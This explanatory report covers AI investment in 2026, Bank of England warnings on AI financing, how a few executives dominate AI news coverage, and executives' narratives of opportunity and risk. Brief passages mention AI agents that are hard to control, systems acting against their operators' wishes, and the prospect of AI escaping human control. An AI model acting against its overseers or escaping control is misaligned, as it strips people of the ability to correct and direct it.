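# How a few prominent people and companies shape public debate about AI investment, opportunity and risk

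## What is being argued about AI investment, and who is doing the arguing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Investment in it rose sharply after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Most people cannot inspect a data centre's order book or test a laboratory's newest model, so they depend on what others tell them. Much of what they hear comes from a small number of company heads, investors and well-known scientists. A *prominent voice* is a person or company whose statements on AI receive a large share of public attention.

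These people argue, often in the same interview, about whether investors will recover the money going into AI and whether the technology will do more good than harm.

### The sums involved

Capital expenditure is company spending on lasting assets, which in this case means mainly data centres and the specialised chips inside them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta publish forecasts of it and revise them through the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the forecasts for 2026, here in billions of US dollars:

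| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The total is a little less certain than it looks, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure may not cover the same twelve months as the others, and Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment. Counting finance leases and customer prepayments raises the number. With those included, the data company FactSet estimated in July that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead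 of Fed Decision* (2026).

How the companies pay for AI investment changed in 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus capital expenditure, fell to negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first time it had been negative in at least a decade (The News International, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn*). In the third quarter it fell further, to negative $9.1 billion. Capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow, and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). To meet its own plan, it still had to spend $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year. Its filing also shows $1.08 trillion of future spending commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*),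 which is roughly two years of revenue at the current rate.

Meta is in a similar but milder position. Its free cash flow fell from $10.63 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.12 billion a year later, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

### The Bank of England's warning

When companies borrow to build AI infrastructure, their shareholders are no longer the only people with a stake in whether AI is profitable. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England expected outside lenders and investors to finance about half of the spending on this infrastructure, mostly through debt.

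Their next warnings were sharper. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says AI investment has supported global growth, but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so the chip maker's investment returns to it as revenue. It is opaque when a technology company leaves a data centre and its debt with a separate entity and promises to lease the building for years. The debt is then off the technology company's balance sheet, but the company must still pay the lease.

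Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that bond sales by "hyperscalers", the firms that run data centres on the largest scale, will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the sector borrows more than the British government does. Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank expects financing needs to grow again in 2027.

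Officials in London described how a crash could spread, but did not forecast one. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, AI shares could fall. Funds that bought those shares with borrowed money might then sell other holdings, including government bonds, to repay their lenders, and this could hurt people who never owned an AI share. A week earlier, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported similar worries at the European Central Bank and on the committee that sets American interest rates.

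### Two disputes with one premise

The first dispute is over whether the spending will pay off, and both sides can cite the same accounts. Third-quarter revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other firms, rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Those increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody wants the product.

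The costs of AI investment reach company accounts gradually, because accountants spread the price of a machine over the years it will be used. If the assets bought with Alphabet's $200 billion of spending in 2026 lasted five years on average (an assumption for illustration, since chips wear out faster than buildings), they would add $40 billion to each year's costs, and 2027's spending would add more. Google Cloud's operating income, at the third-quarter rate, is about $44 billion a year. The business therefore has to keep growing quickly just to keep its profits from falling, and accounts can't show whether it will. In July 2026, Bank of England officials pointed to "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" and over companies' ability to earn money from AI, as quoted in Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence Bank of England says*.

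It also matters who is supposed to profit. AI could do everything its makers promise and still ruin some of its investors if competition drives prices down to cost, because customers would then keep the gains.

The second dispute is over whether hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines, faster science and cheaper services, outweigh lost jobs, fraud, cyberattacks, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Central bankers have joined this dispute too. In the same November report, the Bank of England cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and counted AI among the causes of rising cyber risk.

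The two disputes are linked because both depend on how capable AI will become. Someone who says that AI will soon do most office work is warning about unemployment but also, intentionally or not, describing an enormous market. The claim that AI might escape human control also suggests a large market, because it assumes the technology will be powerful. People who think AI is overrated will tend to doubt predictions of both profit and catastrophe, and may worry more about errors, surveillance or wasted electricity.

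However, if AI does harm, or people believe that it does, governments restrict it, courts award damages and customers stay away, all of which lowers the return on investment. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, listed a loss of public trust among the risks to financial stability, along with markets overvaluing the returns and profits coming late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Social media is an earlier example. After years of argument over whether it harms teenagers' mental health, Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter to settle claims by American states, and its operating profit fell 37%, Xinhua reported.

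So an answer to the second dispute does not by itself settle the first. Someone who believes AI is dangerous might buy AI shares because they think the technology must be powerful, or sell them because they expect the danger to bring restrictions.

### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain or lose

Sundar Pichai at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon have already committed money to AI. They need shareholders to stay and lenders to keep lending, and admitting doubt publicly would make both harder. In Meta's October results release (2026), Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off". He is less exposed to shareholder disagreement than the other three. Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise cash while protecting his control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties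 hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

The heads of companies that develop AI models, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have relied on outside capital from the start. They also warn of grave dangers from what they build, which makes it harder to tell what serves their interests. These warnings can drive away customers and lead to regulation, but they can also advertise the product's power. Strict rules may also favor an established company, which can afford to comply more easily than a newcomer. These incentives don't show what Altman or Amodei privately believes.

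Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' capital spending, so he loses if they stop ordering. The company is paid before anyone knows whether those customers will profit.

Financiers have conflicting interests. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen own stakes in AI start-ups and gain when others value them highly. Bank chiefs such as Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase run firms that earn fees for arranging bonds and may lose money on loans that go bad. Short sellers make money when a share price falls. Michael Burry, who famously bet against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, has bet against Nvidia. Central bankers have no position to defend, but they have an incentive to warn, because the public will blame them for a crash they failed to mention and will soon forget a warning that came to nothing.

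The best-known AI scientists often have or have had an *industry affiliation*, which is a job, paid role or other formal tie to a company. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's risks. Yann LeCun, who thinks fears about those risks are exaggerated, spent over a decade at Meta before leaving to start his own AI company. Scientists stake their reputations on their forecasts, and some also raise money for institutes or firms whose purpose depends on a particular view of the future.

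Campaigners need attention and donations, and raising alarm brings in both. They disagree about which dangers matter most. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause, stresses catastrophe, while researchers such as Timnit Gebru stress harm that AI is already doing and regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from it. Politicians can claim credit for data centres, jobs and a lead over rival countries, but they also answer to voters who worry about electricity bills and work.

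A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Google Cloud's revenue, for example, is the same no matter who cites it. Forecasts deserve more suspicion because listeners have little to check them against except the forecaster's record.

### How talk could matter

Researchers have described several ways in which public statements might have effects, and three of them fit this debate.

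*Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues people think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in a 1972 article. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. The match alone cannot show that the news influenced voters, because editors also cover what already worries their readers. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later addressed that problem by showing people different edited versions of television news. Those who saw more about an issue came to rate it as more important.

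*Framing* means influencing how people understand an issue by choosing what to stress and what to leave out. Alphabet's October results are an example. According to Xinhua, Pichai stressed that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that the Gemini app had a billion users. Rijo led with the negative cash flow. Both accounts were accurate, but each on its own gives a different impression of the company.

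The *sociology of expectations*, a branch of the study of science and technology, holds that shared predictions attract money and people, and can thereby help bring about what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, a pace he later relaxed to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to treat the forecast as a target. Each firm planned to meet it because it expected its competitors to, and the industry eventually wrote joint roadmaps around it.

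AI investment partly follows the same pattern. A company head forecasts huge demand, lenders buy the bonds, builders put up the data centres, and rivals follow for fear of being left behind. The computing capacity then exists, as forecast, but customers still have to want it at a price that covers the cost. Predictions of danger can instead make themselves less likely to come true. If they bring money into safety research or lead a government to act, they may prevent the harm, and the person who made them will look wrong.

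### Being heard, being believed and changing an outcome

A prominent person can be heard, be believed, or change an outcome such as an investment or a law, and each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. Counting mentions and quotations shows only who gets heard, and how much. Finding out whether listeners believe them takes surveys or, better, experiments that compare people who received a message with people who did not. To show that a statement changed an outcome, a researcher must estimate what would have happened without it, which is usually the hardest part.

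The three do not always occur together. News organisations on several continents carried the Bank of England's warnings, and any serious investor must have seen them. Yet the four companies raised their combined spending plans by about $80 billion between January and October 2026. Microsoft did trim its forecast, but according to Fitzgerald this was because other firms delivered capacity late. The figures cannot rule out the possibility that the plans would have grown even faster without the Bank's warnings.

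Pichai, by contrast, went ahead with Alphabet's spending without convincing all of its investors. In July he defended the spending as a long-term decision, according to The News International, but the shares still fell, and some of the investors who heard him were evidently not convinced enough to keep theirs. He could proceed because he runs the company. A chief executive with a budget can change an outcome without persuading anybody, whereas a scientist or campaigner has to persuade someone who has the money or the power to make rules.

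## How concentrated is the debate, and why do the same people keep being heard?

Being heard is easier to measure than being believed or changing an outcome, because it mostly takes counting. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few people or organisations receive most of the mentions or quotations. Researchers measure it by listing the *sources* in a set of news reports, meaning the people or organisations that each report quotes or relies on. Some count mentions instead, which software can do quickly, but this includes people who say nothing in the article, such as a chief executive who is being sued. The counts of AI coverage since 2018 mostly have similar findings, but they differ too much in method, country and outlet to show a trend.

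### Early counts

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets and found that 33% of the unique sources came from industry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024), Nielsen noted that this was almost twice the share from academia. Most of the sources still came from outside industry.

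Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and the industry sources were mostly chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*.

A year later, J. Scott Brennen, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and two colleagues studied which academics get into the news. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, they used Google Scholar profiles to identify the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most-cited in the US. They then searched for those names alongside words related to AI in 34 British and 80 American outlets, looking at coverage from September 1980 to September 2019.

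| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most-mentioned academics' share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70% |
| The same ten people's share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Academics with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |
| Academics with an industry affiliation | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |

Everyone in the sample was a leading academic, at least by citations, yet more than half never appeared in the news. The researchers found no statistical relation between how often other academics cited someone and how often the news mentioned them. A tie to a company did predict mentions. In their model, academics with such a tie received an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as those without one in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US, with a large margin of error. Simple averages from the table,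 which don't depend on a model, give smaller but still large gaps of about 8 times in the UK and 11 times in the US.

The study covered only academics, so it cannot show how much attention company heads received by comparison. It also ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024, but does not say how many articles or people it included. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, as did 61% of the people mentioned. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat works at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and wants journalists to use a wider range of sources, so Barakat began the research with a view of the problem. The 67% is about double the British figure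 from 2018, but a newspaper that covers Silicon Valley closely would probably quote more technology workers in any year.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Company sources were less dominant in Spain. *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* ("Who can speak about artificial intelligence?"; Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) covers every article with AI in its headline in the digital editions of El País and El Mundo from January to June 2025. The 311 articles contained 529 personal sources. About 49% were company managers, consultants or others from the private sector, 31% were academics and 13% came from government. Two newspapers can't represent a country's media, but the academics' share is well above the 17% in the British study. This may be partly because Spain has no company like OpenAI or Google.

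The fullest counts for named individuals across many countries come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and communications advice. Its 2025 study, *Hype, hope or harm?*, covered 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. CARMA rated the tone of the coverage and measured how attention was divided among AI leaders. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that Sam Altman received 33% of that attention, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, 27%, and Dario Amodei 4%.

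Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated the exercise for CARMA with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, this time in 45 markets. Musk had moved ahead of Altman, and Amodei had risen to 17%. Both datasets predate the November 2026 stock-market listing of Amodei's company, Anthropic, and the listing may have raised his share again.

CARMA writes for people who manage companies' reputations and has a commercial interest in the idea that a leader's visibility matters. That interest is more a reason to be careful with its advice than to doubt its ranking, since the firm has no obvious motive to put one chief executive above another.

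### How many voices is that?

A list of percentages is hard to compare with another list. The *effective number of voices* turns it into one figure, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of attention:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If five people each had a fifth of the attention, each square would be 0.04, the sum would be 0.2, and N would be 5. If one of the five got nearly all the attention, N would fall towards 1, even though five names were still on the list. The sum of squares is also the chance that two mentions picked at random are of the same person.

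Competition regulators use the same arithmetic to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) applies it to the owners of news websites in 77 countries. The UK has 215 identified owners, but the BBC gets 40% of the traffic counted, so the market is as concentrated as one with about five owners with equal traffic.

Here is the calculation for CARMA's two sets of shares:

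| Leader | 2025 share | Squared | Early 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 33% | 0.1089 | 28% | 0.0784 |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 27% | 0.0729 | 30% | 0.0900 |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 13% | 0.0169 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 9% | 0.0081 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 5% | 0.0025 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 4% | 0.0016 | 17% | 0.0289 |
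| Others | 9% | 0.003 at most | 8% | 0.0018 |
| Sum of squares | | about 0.21 | | about 0.21 |
| Effective number of voices | | about 4.7 | | about 4.7 |

The 2025 row for "others" is based on the assumption that nobody left off the list had a larger share than Amodei. In 2026 the others were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (3%), Andy Jassy of Amazon (2%), Tim Cook of Apple (2%) and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI (1%).

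In both periods, attention among AI leaders was as concentrated as if between four and five people had shared it equally. That figure barely changed even though Amodei's share quadrupled and Zuckerberg's more than halved. The top three's combined share went from 73% to 75%. Coverage of companies is somewhat less concentrated than coverage of their leaders. Sanchis gives company shares for early 2026 that range from 21% for OpenAI to 1% for Salesforce, and the same calculation on those shares gives the equivalent of about eight companies with equal coverage.

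The ten shares for 2026 add up to 100%, so they divide only the attention that went to those ten leaders, and N could never exceed ten. An N below five therefore doesn't mean that fewer than five people make up the AI debate. N for the whole debate would depend on the ten leaders' share of all mentions. If they received half and thousands of other people thinly shared the rest, N would be about 19. If they received a quarter, it would be about 76.

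As a rough comparison, the 2019 data imply that N was at most about 17 for the UK and 20 for the US. These limits assume that the ten most-mentioned academics in each country split their combined share (76.9% in the UK) equally. Attention within the top ten was surely uneven, so the true values must be lower.

Sanchis also divided commentators by type. In early 2026, 30% were chief executives, 25% other senior executives, 22% regulators and 14% academics. CARMA had put chief executives at 43% the year before, but their share may not have fallen. The summary of the 2026 report describes it as "almost half", which does not match the report's own chart, and the firm may have grouped executives differently in the two years. It is safer to conclude that a little over half of the commentators in 2026 were chief executives or other senior executives.

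Some of this attention is unwanted. Musk's share includes coverage of regulators' inquiries into Grok, xAI's chatbot, so a high share does not mean that reporters mostly passed on what he wanted to say.

### From announcement to quotation

Counts can show that attention is uneven, but not why. Most of what researchers know about the reasons comes from Brennen and colleagues' interviews with UK-based technology journalists. Interviews are good evidence of how journalists explain their habits, but they cannot show how much each habit adds to the concentration.

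News coverage usually starts with an event, and a company can create one by announcing a product. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes such launches as staged media events, a technique that technology firms developed from Apple's keynote presentations. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free tool on a public web page and coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms. Anyone could try it and post the result, so users produced much of the publicity. Nearly 60% of AI articles in the British study concerned industry products and announcements, and the obvious person to quote in a story about a company's announcement is the head of the company.

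Press offices then bring the event to reporters. One British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many cannot match what a large company spends. Nobody in the study traced articles to press releases, so the size of their effect on coverage is unknown.

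Deadlines narrow the choice of sources further, because a familiar source will probably call back with a clear quote before the article is due, while a new one takes time to find and may say nothing usable. According to one journalist, reporters stick with "somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", perhaps for too long. Several journalists at tabloids or online-only outlets also had to meet traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects, and presumably names, that had drawn readers before.

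After that, other journalists can reuse the quotation without speaking to the researcher. Some of the journalists admitted taking quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases. A tabloid reporter described rewriting the material instead of pasting it, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". One interview can therefore put a researcher in many articles, each of which makes the name easier for the next reporter to find. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process among scientists in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel's line that whoever has will be given more. Through this process, a small early difference, or even luck, can lead to a big gap in attention without any matching gap in knowledge.

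Companies also hire the people whom journalists already call. Many leading academics have taken leave from their universities to work for a technology firm or have split their time between the two. One journalist complained, with some exaggeration, that everybody in the field ended up at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This hiring makes the strong link between industry ties and news mentions hard to interpret. A company's press office may make its researchers famous, or companies may recruit researchers who are already famous. The Reuters Institute team acknowledged both possibilities, but its model did not compare each person's mentions before and after the job began, which would help to tell the two apart.

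Finally, companies have information that nobody else has. A reporter who wants to know what an unreleased model can do, how much it cost to train or how many people use it has to ask its maker. An outside academic can comment on the answer but usually can't check it. Barakat saw the effect in the wording of The New York Times, which tended to call industry insiders "AI experts" when discussing what a system could do but presented a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners appeared less often, typically as sceptics.

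Sometimes the dispute is itself about access. Musk's social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied antisemitic posts on the platform, accusing it of breaking X's terms of use. After a judge dismissed the case, the newspaper quoted the group's head, Imran Ahmed, on the right to do such research. In Barakat's account, the article then turned to Musk's other lawsuits instead of the growing limits on researchers' access to data from platforms such as Reddit and Meta. This is only one article, and Musk's lawsuits are also news. None of the counts measures how much exclusive access contributes, which is a significant gap because it may be the hardest cause for a newsroom to address.

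Some of the concentration in the news reflects how few people hold power over AI, rather than a failure of journalism. Altman and Zuckerberg decide how their companies spend tens of billions of dollars, and an article about that spending would be worse if it left them out. This defence works less well for academics, because reporters quote them for their knowledge, and the 2019 figures show no link between how often academics are mentioned and their standing among other researchers.

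Amodei's rise tests these explanations, because press offices and deadlines did not change much between 2025 and 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's public clashes with the American government over export controls and the military use of AI, and concludes that years of presenting itself as the careful company finally worked. A simpler explanation is that a fight between a government and a well-known company is news whatever the company stands for. Either way, a person can join the top group quickly. But Amodei already ran one of the largest AI companies, and no trade unionist or independent academic has risen in the same way.

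### Who is missing?

Some groups are fairly consistently underrepresented. In early 2026, trade unions made up 1% of the commentators in CARMA's count, and campaign groups and think tanks 3%, although possible job losses were among the most common objections to AI in the same coverage. Nielsen summarises research on Canada which found that established news media treated AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices.

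Women made up 27% of the sources in the Spanish newspapers. They were 40% of sources in articles about education and 37% in articles about health, but only 19% in strictly technological articles. In the 2019 study, 18 of the 300 academics were women. Eight American women received 11.4% of the mentions, more than their share of the sample, while ten British women received 1.4%. With so few women in the sample, one or two well-known people can change these percentages considerably.

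Artists are a good test of whether people directly affected by AI are heard, because developers trained image and music generators on their work. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) compared a survey of 252 working American artists with 125 public documents about AI art from 2013 to 2025, including news, podcasts, research papers and legal filings.

For a July 2026 revision that updated all the results, the researchers cut the documents into 1,736 passages and used a language model to place them on a map where passages with similar meanings lie close together. They sorted the passages into 20 topics. They then turned the artists' survey answers into 1,259 short statements, such as one agreeing that AI art models threaten art workers, and placed these on the same map. Two topics contained 94.9% of the artists' statements. Fifteen topics, which made up 58%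 of the public discussion, had none, including three about copyright and tools for defending artists' work against AI. All of the artists' statements about ownership were in a topic mainly about whether AI art is authentic.

The researchers conclude that the public debate discusses artists without including them. However, they measured how closely survey statements resemble public texts, and did not count whom the texts quote. One of the "empty" topics was called "Artist Reflections on Technology", which suggests that artists do speak there, but not in sentences like those in the survey. The survey statements were also built from a few fixed templates, which tends to make them resemble one another. To test for this, the researchers compared the artists' statements with short sentences of a similar form from the public documents, and the separation remained almost as strong. This reduces the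 doubt but does not remove it, because those sentences did not come from the same templates. The study is decent evidence that the debate about AI art focuses on different matters from those the survey asked artists about, and weaker evidence that nobody asks artists to speak.

Another count suggests that fame determines who gets mentioned. *Dream machine* (2026) ranks public figures by how many articles they appear in, using a collection about AI and the creative industries. Altman comes first with 32 articles, followed by Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, with 30. Taylor Swift and Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, have 18 each, and the film directors Steven Soderbergh and James Cameron have 17 and 16 respectively. Even in a debate about art, the head of a technology company appears in more articles than any artist. The list includes only names that appeared in at least three articles,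 so it would miss lesser-known illustrators who were each quoted once, even if there were many of them.

### Did social media let more people in?

Far more people joined the debate on social media, where they can speak without being quoted by a journalist, than in newspapers. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million posts about ChatGPT from Twitter, now X, covering the two months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The posts came from 1.6 million users in 117 countries, an average of about 2.4 posts per user.

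The researchers worked out users' occupations and compared the skills those jobs require. People in jobs that need programming or mathematics tended to post early and to be positive. People whose jobs depend on writing, who had more reason to fear the tool, tended to join later and to be more sceptical. Most of the early enthusiasts did not change their minds, but the discussion became more critical over the two months, mainly because sceptics joined it.

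This order matters because journalists use the platform to find out what people think. A reporter who looked in the first week would have found many enthusiastic programmers, and an article based on their posts would have overstated the public's enthusiasm. Twitter's users were also never representative of the population, since technology workers, journalists, consultants and academics used it heavily.

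So social media let more people join the debate. It is less clear whether attention also spread to more people, because the study counted who posted, not whose posts were read. It counted a user with 50 followers and a chief executive with millions as one participant each. The most-mentioned AI leader of early 2026 has owned the platform since October 2022.

### The sources that AI search tools choose

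People increasingly get news from AI tools that search the web and write a summary with links. These tools could spread attention by finding obscure sources, or narrow it by repeatedly citing the same few.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 24,000 conversations that people had with AI search tools between March and May 2025. The answers contained more than 366,000 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. OpenAI's models drew 67% of their news citations from 20 outlets, and more than a third from two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press. The top 20 outlets supplied 32% of news citations for Google's models and 28.5% for those of Perplexity, an AI search company. When users chose the better of two answers, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources detectably affected their choice, so the companies are under little pressure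 from users to vary their news sources.

People who browse for themselves also favour big outlets, so a top-20 share of citations means more when compared with web traffic. Carragher compared the two across 76 countries for five AI systems. In the typical country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Google's Gemini) as concentrated as traffic to the same outlets. If a country's traffic were as concentrated as an even split among ten outlets, Grok's citations would be as concentrated as an even split among about eight, and Gemini's among about five. Some narrowing may be unavoidable, because an answer has space for only a few links. The test questions also came from a commercial collection weighted towards English and the United States.

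Both researchers counted outlets, not people, and neither looked at questions about AI in particular. An answer that cites more newspapers does not necessarily quote more people, because the newspapers might all have reused the same quotation from Altman. An agency like Reuters, with reporters in many countries, may well quote a wider range of people than a dozen small websites that rewrite press releases.

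Commercial agreements also affect which news sources AI tools use. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found that four leading AI tools drew on a narrow and inconsistent range of British news. ChatGPT's top three sources were the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent, and it used the broadcaster GB News more than the BBC. IPPR attributes this to AI companies paying some outlets and giving them priority, using the work of others for free, and leaving out those that block access. There is no evidence that the companies use these arrangements to favour coverage of themselves. But OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose leaders already receive much of the attention in the AI debate, now also influence which newspapers people use to follow it.

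## What do the most prominent people say about opportunity and risk?

The few people who receive most of the attention disagree about AI, and some have changed what they stress over the years.

### Four narratives

In October 2024, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues sorted public talk about generative AI, which produces text and images, into four narratives. IRIS's *New publication* (2024), a notice from one co-author's research institute in Stuttgart, summarises them. The *existential risk* narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with potentially catastrophic results. *Effective accelerationists* want developers to move fast because they expect AI to solve global problems and think the risks are minimal. The third narrative focuses on *immediate social harms*, such as deepfakes and AI's environmental impact. The fourth, *balanced risks*, is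 that rules should address both present and existential dangers.

Most of the prominent voices of 2026 fit a category, but rarely neatly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Musk both belong in the existential risk category, even though they work for companies that are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every field. Wang doubts that people could control it. Musk has said for more than a decade that it will make humans "like pet Labradors", as Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026).

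Marc Andreessen is the clearest accelerationist. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem and named the precautionary principle as an enemy. Zuckerberg sounds similar in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he was surprised that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom". But unlike a pure accelerationist, he has also asked AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

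Amodei is closest to the balanced narrative. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he set out serious risks but warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. LeCun fits none of the four narratives well, since he mainly argues that today's systems are much less capable than the others suppose.

None of the ten leaders in CARMA's 2026 count clearly emphasises immediate social harms. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru do, but they receive far less coverage. Gilardi and his co-authors warn that dominant narratives can skew policy and research at the expense of less publicised concerns, according to the Hertie School, where one of them works.

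### Fourteen texts by AI executives

Sorting people by a few quotations is imprecise. Pérez-Urbina (2025) read a small set of texts much more closely in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. The "doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's term for excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems.

The study began with 19 people, including the heads of large AI companies and the investors behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A search found 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters by them, all at least 750 words long and published since 2017. Pérez-Urbina kept two pieces by each of the seven people who had written the most: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

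Pérez-Urbina then tagged individual sentences. Twelve codes marked parts of the doctrine, such as treating technology as the engine of progress or predicting a near-utopian future, and each had an opposite for sentences that contradicted it. Ten more codes marked how the writer handled a worry about AI, for example by admitting it, dismissing it or proposing a remedy. Pérez-Urbina converted the counts to a rate per 1,000 words, gave each code a weight of one or two, and added them up into a total for the doctrine (P) and a total against it (A). Two scores follow:

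Adherence = P − A

Balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by (P + A)

Balance runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. If P is 10 and A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33. That text favours the doctrine but includes some opposing views.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024), in which he wrote that in future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", was among those that leaned furthest towards it. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned least. Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress.

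Pérez-Urbina also found that positions polarised after ChatGPT's release. The four texts most in favour of the doctrine and the two most against it all date from after the release, but so do ten of the 14 texts overall. If the scores were unrelated to dates, all six would still fall after the release about 7% of the time. Only Pichai and Khosla have texts from both before and after the release, and both moved from a roughly neutral position to a strongly favourable one. This is suggestive, but it is based on only two people.

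In 13 of the texts, the writer admitted a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that fitted the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. The exception was Andreessen, who admits no risks in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina calls the pairing of a risk with a technical remedy insidious, because repetition can make other remedies seem impractical. But the scoring may make the pattern look worse than it is, because admitting a risk adds one point against the doctrine, while proposing a technical remedy adds two points for it. An executive who writes one sentence about a danger and one about a safety test therefore scores as closer to the doctrine, even if the test is the right response.

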